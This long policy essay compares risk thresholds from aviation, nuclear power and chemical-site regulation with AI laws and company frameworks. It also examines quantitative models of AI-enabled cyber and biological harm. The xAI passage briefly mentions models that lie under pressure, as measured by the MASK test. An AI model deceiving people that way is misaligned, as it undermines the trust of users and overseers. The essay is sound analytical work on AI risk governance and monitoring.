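Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from accident records and a guess. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures in an aircraft could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each failure a limit of one in a billion, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

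The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, and the limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is 100 times looser. Anyone who wants AI to meet "the aviation standard" should say which limit they mean.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risk to people who live near a reactor. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of fatal cancer. The Commission argued that an increase this small would hardly change anyone's life.

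Regulators also use the probability of a reactor accident as a measure. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American figures as a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year and a 1 in a million chance of a large radioactive release. France allows only a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage. The paper describes the American figures as requirements, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals as policy, and a plant doesn't automatically lose its licence for missing one.

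Core damage is a measurable condition of a nuclear plant that makes deaths more likely but not certain. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but nobody is known to have died from the radiation. A dangerous capability is similarly a condition of a model. The difference is that nuclear engineers have spent decades working out how often core damage leads to a radioactive release and how many people a release would harm.

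HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 has a more political origin. The agency studied the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where a major accident could have killed many residents. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements to the site. HSE then turned that judgement into a general criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The criterion covers everything one company operates at one location, or a whole pipeline or railway line that carries dangerous goods.

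HSE restricts the criterion to major industrial installations and says it may not be valid for a burst dam or a stadium crush. It would be hard to argue that it is valid for AI, but it is a useful example because it includes both a severity and a frequency, which almost none of the AI figures do.

HSE is also stricter about new risks than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's chance of death would exceed 10 in a million per year, a tenth of its upper limit for the public. It reasons that refusing permission for a housing estate costs far less than making an existing one safe. The same reasoning supports a stricter limit for an unreleased model than for one that thousands of businesses already depend on.

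### The figures in AI laws and company policies

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, then amended it to follow California's definition. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" sets a much higher threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an xAI threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, which for deaths is between those of SB 53 and OpenAI.

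| Source | Harm | Tolerated frequency | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation guidance | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | One kind of failure |
| US nuclear regulator | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per year | One reactor |
| US nuclear regulator | Large radioactive release | 1 in 1 million per year | One reactor |
| HSE | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 per year | One industrial site |
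| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | None stated | A developer's frontier models |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated | OpenAI's models |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | None stated | xAI's models |

The main problem is that the third column is empty for AI. SB 53 specifies which disasters a developer must plan for, but not how likely one is allowed to be. The phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched scenarios without setting a number. One company could put the chance of 60 deaths at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in 50,000, and both could describe their risk as acceptable without contradicting any figure in the law.

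The severities also differ a good deal. An incident that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe and still fall short of OpenAI's severe harm. The definitions also imply different dollar values for a life. California's works out at $20 million per death or serious injury and xAI's at $10 million, both fairly close to the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its definition implies $100 million per person, so a purely economic disaster would have to be very large to count as severe.

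### Comparing one huge disaster with many smaller ones

A single point such as 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 says nothing about accidents that kill 10 people or a million. Regulators extend it with an *F-N curve*, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people (F) against the number of deaths (N). They draw a limit line on the graph, and a site passes if its whole curve stays on or below the line. TU Delft gives the general formula:

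F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the highest tolerated frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α determines how quickly the tolerated frequency falls as accidents get larger. Because both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1, and 100 times rarer if it is −2.

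One hypothetical model has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 50 people, and another has a 1 in 2 million chance per year of causing one that kills a million. Both have an expected toll of 0.5 deaths a year, so anyone who looks only at averages would treat them as equally dangerous. If both lines pass through HSE's point of 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000, C is 0.01 for the slope of −1 and 0.5 for the slope of −2.

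| | First model: 50 deaths | Second model: 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 million |
| Limit with slope −1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Over the limit by | 50 times | 50 times |
| Limit with slope −2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 trillion |
| Over the limit by | 50 times | 1 million times |

Both models fail under either line. With a slope of −1 they fail by the same factor, fifty, because the line allows the same expected toll, 0.01 deaths a year, from accidents of each size. With a slope of −2 the first developer would still have to cut the risk fiftyfold, but the second would have to cut it a millionfold.

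Governments disagree about the slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, used −1 for sites covered by the major-accident regulations. The Dutch limit for industrial sites has a slope of −2 and starts at 1 in 1,000 for a single death. At 50 deaths it allows a frequency of 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. Dutch authorities treat the limit as a reference, so they may permit a site that exceeds it, but they must give reasons for permitting any site, even one that stays below it.

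The usual argument for the steeper slope is that the public is more upset by 1,000 deaths in one explosion than by 1,000 deaths in separate road accidents. A better argument for AI is that a disaster that killed a million people would also overwhelm the hospitals, police and governments that normally limit the damage, so it would probably be more than 20,000 times as bad as one that killed 50. The objection is that the steeper slope makes a person's death count for more if many others die at the same time. In guidance since withdrawn, HSE preferred to judge sites by their average number of deaths per year because some research had questioned such weighting. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch government safety policies, notes that the government weights large tolls more heavily for industrial sites but counts every death equally in its cost-benefit analysis of flood defences.

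For AI, the choice of slope may make little practical difference, at least at the top of the range, because nobody can tell whether a model's chance of killing a million people is 1 in 100 million or 1 in 2 trillion. A regulator could instead end the line at some number of deaths, as F-N limits sometimes do, and prohibit any release with a credible route to a larger disaster. The regulator would then have to define "credible".

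### When F-N lines give odd answers

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued against using these lines to make decisions at all. They objected, among other things, that a site passes or fails on the worst point of its curve, regardless of the rest. Suppose one model has a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of killing exactly 50 people and poses no other danger. It fails the line with a slope of −1, and its expected toll is 0.0125 deaths a year. Another model's curve follows the line exactly from one death up to 1,000. It passes, although its expected toll is about 0.075 deaths a year, six times as high.

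They also showed that the lines can be inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of 1/N per year on the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. One system has an accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 per year, and another has an accident that kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01 per year, so each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit to 2/N, the pair should also be exactly at the limit, but it reaches only 55 percent of it. If the regulator keeps the limit at 1/N, the pair exceeds it by 10 percent.

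A company could exploit this by choosing whether to present its products as one system or several. Evans and Verlander would replace the lines with a rule that minimises average harm, with extra weight for large accidents if society wants it. Their rule is coherent, but it has no upper limit, so it has the same problem as pure cost-benefit analysis. An F-N line is probably still worth having as a check on catastrophic risk, as long as the regulator defines in advance what counts as one system.

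### Sharing a limit among developers

Suppose a government allows each developer a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing 50 or more deaths, and five developers each use the whole allowance. If their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 1 percent over ten years. The government has accepted a total annual risk five times its published limit, and the total will grow if more developers enter the market.

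To keep the whole industry at 1 in 5,000, the government would have to give each of the five developers a limit of 1 in 25,000. Dutch engineers have proposed this approach for hazardous sites. As TU Delft describes it, they start with a national limit and divide it among the sites. Under their formula, doubling the number of sites halves the accident frequency allowed at each. With 1,000 sites and suitable values for the other factors, the formula produces the Dutch limit for chemical plants.

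An equal division is simple, but it would give a small company with one narrow model the same allowance as a company with a billion users, and a company could gain by splitting itself in two. A division by market share would give the largest allowance to whoever sold the most. The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful. If all five developers trained their models in similar ways, the same flaw could appear in every model. That would lower the chance that at least one developer fails in a given year, but make it more likely that several fail together.

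Each developer then has to divide its share among the routes by which its AI could cause a catastrophe. Stanley and colleagues stress that a limit for a whole site covers all of its hazards, so engineers must reduce it before they apply it to a single accident. A developer with an allowance of 1 in 25,000 and four routes, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, could give each route 1 in 100,000. If it tested each route against the full allowance, it could end up with four times the permitted risk.

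### What companies have put in writing

Almost no developer has published a number that would make these calculations possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None stated the probability at which a harm of a given severity becomes unacceptable. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 percent and xAI at 13 percent.

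The scores measure what companies wrote down and are weak evidence of how carefully they behave. SaferAI, which produced the scores, also chose criteria that favour numerical limits, so a company that distrusts such numbers was bound to score badly. Still, if a company doesn't say how much risk it accepts, outsiders have to infer it from the company's safeguards and may not notice if it accepts more the following year.

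xAI did publish numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, xAI's policy of August 2025 set two limits on test scores. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

Both figures are *key risk indicators*, measurable quantities that stand in for risk but don't measure harm. An indicator is only informative if somebody has worked out how it relates to harm, and the Future of Life Institute found that xAI hadn't tied the limits to specific threats or safeguards. If a model answers 1 in 20 forbidden questions at random, someone who rephrases the same question 14 times has a better than even chance of an answer. Whether anybody dies depends on what the answer contains, who is asking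 and what else they need. The honesty limit is even further from an estimate of damage, since a model that lies 49 percent of the time would meet it.

The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, although Z.ai had promised one at the Seoul summit under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai.

### Odds for the worst case

A few scientists have asked what chance of losing control of AI altogether would be tolerable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws a comparison with nuclear power, where regulators expect operators to show that a meltdown is very unlikely. He argues that because human extinction would be incomparably worse, AI developers should have to show that it is far less likely still.

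Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a highly advanced system. He calls this figure the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. His precedent is the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists on the project had worried might ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton was willing to go ahead only if the chance of that was below about three in a million.

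Compton's figure, a three in a million chance of killing everyone, means 24,000 expected deaths in today's population of eight billion. The F-N line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point would limit the chance of that many deaths to about 1 in 800 billion per year. This limit is useless as a standard, because it would mean one extinction in a period more than 50 times the age of the universe, and no test of an AI system could confirm it. HSE never meant its criterion for anything remotely like this. But the comparison shows that even Compton's figure, a famous example of scientific caution, allowed far more risk than a regulator would accept from a chemical plant, once the size of the disaster is taken into account.

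Russell's argument is more useful for assigning the burden of proof. If a developer can't show that the chance of extinction is below even 1 in 10,000, the American figure for core damage at one reactor, there is little point in debating whether the limit should be 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

### Who should choose the number

In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, including food, medicines, aviation and nuclear power, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products comply. AI companies currently decide for themselves. The twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored almost zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set them.

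As with the climate guardrails, experts can't settle the number alone. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in England. Deaths in such activities had been rare, and the government normally required licences only for much more dangerous work. The public still wanted licences, and the government introduced them in 1996. In its account of nuclear risk, HSE says many experts thought ordinary people would struggle to understand risk figures or would prefer to believe there was no risk. HSE published the figures because it believed people should have an accurate account of the dangers and of how companies control them.

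Governments have weaknesses too. Stanley and colleagues report that British chemical companies warned that strict limits would put them at a disadvantage in the world market, and that by 2018 the government still hadn't settled how to apply limits on large accidents. AI companies can make a stronger case for the same complaint, since customers can switch to a foreign model much more easily than to a foreign chemical plant. A national government also has little reason to count deaths abroad, although a model released in California could help someone kill people in Lagos or Jakarta.

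British practice for chemical plants may be a workable compromise. Each company chooses its own risk criteria but usually has to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's. An AI regulator could publish a minimum standard that sets a severity, a frequency, a baseline year and a share for each developer, and let companies adopt something stricter. The first number would be partly arbitrary, like aviation's figure of 100 failure conditions, but people outside the companies could see it and argue for a different one.

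## Estimating whether a system stays below the limit

A regulator that limits added damage to, say, $1 billion a year needs an estimate of how much damage a particular AI system would add. Engineers in other industries have made such estimates for decades, but the methods for AI are only a few years old. One of the most detailed comes from SaferAI, the group that scored companies' safety policies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for turning information about an AI system's abilities into a numerical estimate of harm.

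### Six steps from a test score to a figure for harm

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. One scenario might be a criminal gang that attacks small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
2. They build a risk model for each scenario. It contains the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack works and the damage from a successful attack.
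3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. This is the baseline.
4. They choose key risk indicators, such as test scores, that show how much an AI system could help.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if the attackers had a system with a given score. The change is the uplift.
6. Analysts combine the estimates into a total with a range around it.

For one scenario, the calculation is the same as for the hacking model's added damage:

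Added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. The label 1 marks values with the AI system, and 0 marks values in the baseline. Analysts then add up the results for all the scenarios.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If 800 of 10,000 results exceed the limit, the estimated chance of exceeding it is 8 percent, which a regulator can compare with the highest chance it accepts.

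The ranges also affect the average. Suppose each of four quantities is equally likely to be half or double its best guess. Each then averages 1.25 times its best guess, so the average result is about 2.4 times the product of the best guesses. A developer that reports only best guesses can therefore understate the expected harm even if no single guess is wrong.

Diagramming the steps of an attack has some value even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it makes it easier to notice when two abilities that look harmless in separate tests may together be enough to complete the attack. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as job losses.

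### Chains of steps and alternative routes

An attack usually fails if any one of its necessary steps fails, so analysts multiply the steps' chances of success. If an attack has five steps and each works 80 percent of the time, it succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 90 percent, the attack succeeds about 59 percent of the time, nearly twice as often.

The result is very different if one step is hard and AI doesn't help with it. Suppose the fifth step works only 1 percent of the time. Even if AI made the other four steps certain to work, the attack would still succeed only 1 percent of the time.

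Alternative routes raise the chance of success. A hacker might enter a network by tricking an employee, which works 30 percent of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20 percent. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. This is less than the sum of 50 percent because both routes sometimes work. An analyst who models only one route will underestimate the risk.

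Each probability in a chain has to be the chance that attackers who have completed the earlier steps will also complete the next one. A gang that can break into a bank's network is probably also good at hiding there. Suppose an attack has two steps and half of all hackers can do each. If 90 percent of those who can do the first can also do the second, 45 percent of all hackers can do both. An analyst who treats the steps as unrelated would estimate only 25 percent.

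### How experts estimated the help that AI gives hackers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It divided the attacks into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and used scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of an AI system's ability.

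Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between. This is a version of the Delphi method, which many fields use when data are scarce. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

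The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is unsurprising, since a probability can't exceed 100 percent but the number of attackers could double or grow tenfold. They also disagreed more when they had to imagine an AI system that could solve harder test problems. This is a problem for anyone setting a limit, because the most capable systems are the most likely to exceed it.

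The language models' probability estimates were similar to the human experts', but their quantity estimates were often much lower, so they predicted less total risk. They were also more confident. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. A developer that replaced its human experts with language models would probably get a lower risk estimate that looked more certain, and it would be relying on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems.

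In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI systems of the time increased expected damage. No single factor explained the increase, since AI contributed to the number, success and cost of attacks, and neither novices nor advanced groups consistently gained more. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could identify the specific estimate they disputed, which is difficult when a report only calls a risk "significant".

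The indicators also go out of date quickly. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models solved about 93 percent of Cybench by July 2026, so the test had become little use for telling them apart.

### A $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues used a simpler version of the method to estimate the harm from public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Their baseline is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure is based on surveys of British businesses and American individuals and on global spending on cybersecurity. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which is best read as a lower bound.

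Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assumed that AI would add 5,000 attempts, 60 percent of which would succeed, raising the total by $12 billion. The 60 percent comes from a test in which the model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts.

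| Kind of attack | Baseline a year | Added by AI under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud and ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
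| Attacks on infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The total depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate an exposure of $67.9 billion under public access and assume that publishing the weights would double it to $135.8 billion. The estimate falls to $39.3 billion for public access with stronger safety filters, $0.32 billion for access limited to vetted customers, and less than $0.01 billion for use only inside the company. To meet a reference of $1 billion a year, which they take from California's SB 53, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level (1 ÷ 67.9).

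Analysts also break exposure down into parts that an auditor could measure. Suppose that vetting lets in 10 percent of would-be attackers, refusals remove half of the model's usefulness to them, usage limits halve their attempts and monitoring misses 40 percent of what they do. Multiplying the fractions that remain gives an exposure of 1 percent. But stolen accounts and stolen weights create a separate route that vetting doesn't block, so analysts add that exposure to the total. If it comes to another 1 percent, the total is 2 percent and the developer misses the target.

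### How well the estimate holds up

Anterola and colleagues present their inputs as illustrative assumptions and warn against using them for release decisions without independent checks. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to make the baseline add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown isn't independent evidence. They also used a single value for each quantity, although the method calls for ranges.

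The calculation leaves out defensive uses of AI. Anterola and colleagues set aside whether a limit should allow such offsets and tested what would happen if defenders blocked some of the added harm in the first two rows of the table, where the researchers believe defensive AI is most mature.

| Share of low-skill harm that defenders block | Added harm that remains |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
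| 25 percent | $55.5 billion |
| 50 percent | $43.1 billion |
| 75 percent | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

Even the last figure is far above $1 billion, but almost all of it comes from attacks on large companies and depends on the 60 percent success rate. That rate comes from a simulated network, whereas a real company has staff who might notice the attack. Anterola and colleagues also calculated a success rate by multiplying the probabilities of eight steps, taken from the SaferAI cyber study, and got only 8.4 percent. They leave this lower rate out of the total, partly because the probabilities describe a ransomware attack rather than the takeover of a whole network, but they admit that they can't explain the sevenfold gap.

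The lower rate would reduce the $18.25 billion to about $2.8 billion. If the true baseline were also $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the figure would fall to about $0.55 billion, which is under the reference. So the conclusion about public access holds under any one of these changes but not under all of them together.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. It counts only the extra attacks that AI causes and ignores any help AI gives existing attackers. If attackers in the first three rows of the table also succeeded at the higher rates in all their existing attempts, the estimate would rise by another $96.5 billion. The number of attacks could also grow far more than the assumed 2 to 20 percent if AI agents carried them out with little supervision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical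 skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month.

A bigger weakness is that the total hardly depends on whether the model is an expert hacker. If the model had failed every attempt to take over the simulated network, the estimate would still be about $49.9 billion, nearly fifty times the $1 billion reference. To stay below the limit with public access, a model would have to increase phishing attempts by less than 0.3 percent, and other attacks by similarly small amounts. Few popular chatbots would meet that condition. A limit of $1 billion on all added cybercrime would therefore come close to banning public access to capable AI, which California's legislators probably did not intend.

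Their $1 billion figure is for a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is an annual total, mostly from small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. Their assumptions allow a closer comparison. In the table's last row, a successful attack costs $3 billion or more, and AI adds about 0.0026 successes a year, or one every 380 years. A regulator that tolerated 1 in 5,000 a year, the frequency HSE uses for accidents that kill 50 people, would still reject public access. However, this result depends on the least certain numbers in the calculation, because Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of the added success rates for these attacks and kept them small but above zero.

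The finding that vetted access stays below the reference is also sensitive to its assumptions. The estimate of $0.32 billion assumes that vetting and monitoring cut exposure to 0.1 percent for the lowest-skilled criminals and 9 percent for the most capable state hackers. Nobody has measured these figures for a real system. If exposure were a little over three times as high as assumed, the estimate would exceed the reference.

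### What Bayesian networks add

The SaferAI method works through one attack scenario at a time. Jackson and colleagues propose a wider model called a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of connected causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each point. The table for "the attack succeeds" might list a different probability for each combination of the attacker's skill, the AI system's ability and the target's defences. Analysts then don't have to treat these factors as unrelated, and they can include improvements in both attack and defence. The two approaches overlap, because Murray and colleagues also represent their baseline scenarios as small networks.

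A network also makes an estimate easy to update. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can write phishing emails good enough to fool trained staff. They then run a test that a model with this ability would pass 90 percent of the time and a weaker model 30 percent of the time. If the new model passes, the chance rises to 43 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.42). Analysts could update it again after a real incident.

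The drawback is the amount of information required. Experts have to supply eight probabilities for an outcome that depends on three yes-or-no factors, and 1,024 for one that depends on ten. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as defenders responding to an attack and hackers then changing tactics. A detailed diagram can also make guesses look more precise than they are. Jackson and colleagues (2026) report that participants in a risk-modelling workshop of 22 experts doubted whether more complex models were worthwhile when the data are so poor.

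### Why the estimates for biology stop short of a number

For biological weapons, there is no historical data for any of the three terms in the formula. Modern attempts at sophisticated attacks are so rare that their number is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a numerical limit. Experts can still give estimates, but they have no past attacks to check them against. The absence of attacks does provide a rough upper bound on the existing risk.

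Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. AI systems help most with information. Leading models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology problems, and human experts roughly 22 percent. But obtaining materials, producing a usable weapon and releasing it also take physical work and skills learned through practice. If one of these stages nearly always fails, excellent planning makes little difference to the overall chance of success.

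This protection may weaken, because laboratory robots and AI tools for biological design could turn some physical obstacles into information problems. Attackers may also have several ways to complete a stage, and a chain that includes only one of them will understate the danger.

The other obstacle is measurement. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers every stage, still separates strong models from weaker ones and has outside validation. Anthropic's own trials come closest. In May 2025, people who used its models scored 1.82 times as high as those who didn't. In November, the ratio was 1.97 with a newer model, just short of the company's warning level of 2. A later model was slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these changes could be due to chance.

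They do describe what a future trigger might look like. Experts would estimate a range for the uplift at each stage, and analysts would simulate the whole chain. The trigger would apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the simulation's 90th percentile, a deliberately pessimistic result, and the gains came at the physical stages.

### A laboratory trial and a forecast

The best direct evidence about physical work comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

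These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from cutting the success rate to about a fifth to nearly tripling it. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out the doubling that Anterola and colleagues suggest as a trigger. Reliably detecting a doubling would take roughly 700 participants. The trial also didn't test trained biologists or the models of 2026, and it wasn't meant to show how many people would attempt an attack.

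For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. With strong safeguards on AI models and on companies that sell synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4 percent.

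If these forecasts are right, AI without the safeguards would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, 1,200 times a limit of 1 in 100,000. Even with the safeguards, it would add 0.1 points, 100 times that limit. An event with a 0.3 percent yearly chance happens about once in 333 years, so nobody will be able to check the forecasts in time to use them. The experts also misjudged the pace of AI. Most expected models to match the virologists on the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025. This is a reason to treat their exact figures with caution, though it doesn't discredit their views on what would follow.

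Some people would prefer this direct kind of question for cyberattacks as well. One objection, in a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, is that experts who know everything a model can do would estimate its annual risk better if asked for it directly than if their answers about separate steps were combined. This may well be true, because a single question avoids multiplying errors across steps and lets experts allow for routes that the analysts forgot. But nobody can tell from the answer which assumption produced it or which safeguard would lower it. It would be sensible to ask both ways and investigate any large gap.

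### What risk modellers still cannot do

Insurers can compare their flood models with records of past floods. The experts at the risk-modelling workshop had no such records for AI catastrophes, and waiting for them would mean waiting for the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. Even for ordinary cybercrime, comparing predictions with recorded damage is a weak check. Murray and colleagues suggest that modellers should revise a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears. But an increase of $67.9 billion would be only about 14 percent of a $500 billion baseline. Because the baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, an increase of that size might not show up in the data.

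Modellers can test parts of a model. A trial like Hong's, for example, checks only a few steps of a biological scenario. Analysts can also vary each input and see how much the result changes, which shows where better data would help most. Jackson and colleagues point out, though, that a model can pass such tests and still fail to match the real world.

Another problem is that analysts can work through only some of the possible attacks, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can prove that a system exceeds a limit, but to prove that it stays below one, a regulator needs an estimate of how much harm it could plausibly cause. The workshop participants had no agreed way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

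Risk models also become outdated as defenders fix weaknesses, criminals change their methods and developers release stronger systems. Workshop participants wanted modellers to record the assumption behind each number and to revise the model when new evidence contradicts an assumption, not just on a fixed date. They also worried that too few people do this work to keep the models up to date.

For now, comparisons are more reliable than estimates of total harm. Two models may give different dollar figures but both show that one safeguard reduces harm more than another. In the cyber estimate, vetted access is far safer than public access, and publishing the weights is the most dangerous option. This ranking is much more convincing than the estimate that AI adds $67.9 billion of harm.

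### Convenient estimates

A numerical limit gives a developer a reason to produce an estimate below it. The best-known warning comes from the American space shuttle. *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights.

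An AI developer would find it even easier to produce a reassuring estimate, because small adjustments multiply. If it halves its estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the success rate and the damage per successful attack, the total falls by a factor of 16, though each change might look defensible by itself.

This is a serious objection to letting companies assess their own systems, but it isn't a good reason to abandon numerical estimates. The engineers' estimate for the shuttle was quite close to the actual failure rate. Because managers and engineers both gave probabilities, Feynman could show that they differed by a factor of a thousand. If everyone had called the shuttle "safe", the disagreement would have been much easier to miss.

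One remedy is to have outsiders make their own estimate. Some participants at the risk-modelling workshop wanted developers to produce the first risk model and independent evaluators to challenge or extend it with their own information. They also noted that an organisation shouldn't advise a developer and later audit the same work. But an independent estimate only helps if somebody has to act on it. NASA, for example, launched despite having the engineers' more realistic view.

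A regulator can also require developers to estimate harm as a range, and apply the limit to its upper end. A developer whose best estimate is $0.5 billion but whose range reaches $4 billion would fail a $1 billion limit. It could then add safeguards or collect evidence that narrows the range. Under this rule, developers would no longer benefit from being uncertain about the harm. They might be tempted to state a range that is too narrow, which is another reason for outsiders to check. Outsiders could compare a developer's earlier ranges with what happened, at least for measures of smaller events, such as the share of banned users who open new accounts.

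Audits are most useful for the measurable parts of a calculation. Nobody can verify a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe by observation, but an auditor can try to register 1,000 fake companies and count how many pass the vetting, or send the model forbidden requests and count how many the monitoring misses. If a developer says its controls keep out 98.5 percent of misuse and 200 of the fake companies get in, the auditor can reject the estimate without modeling how a catastrophe would happen.

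## Writing a capability trigger

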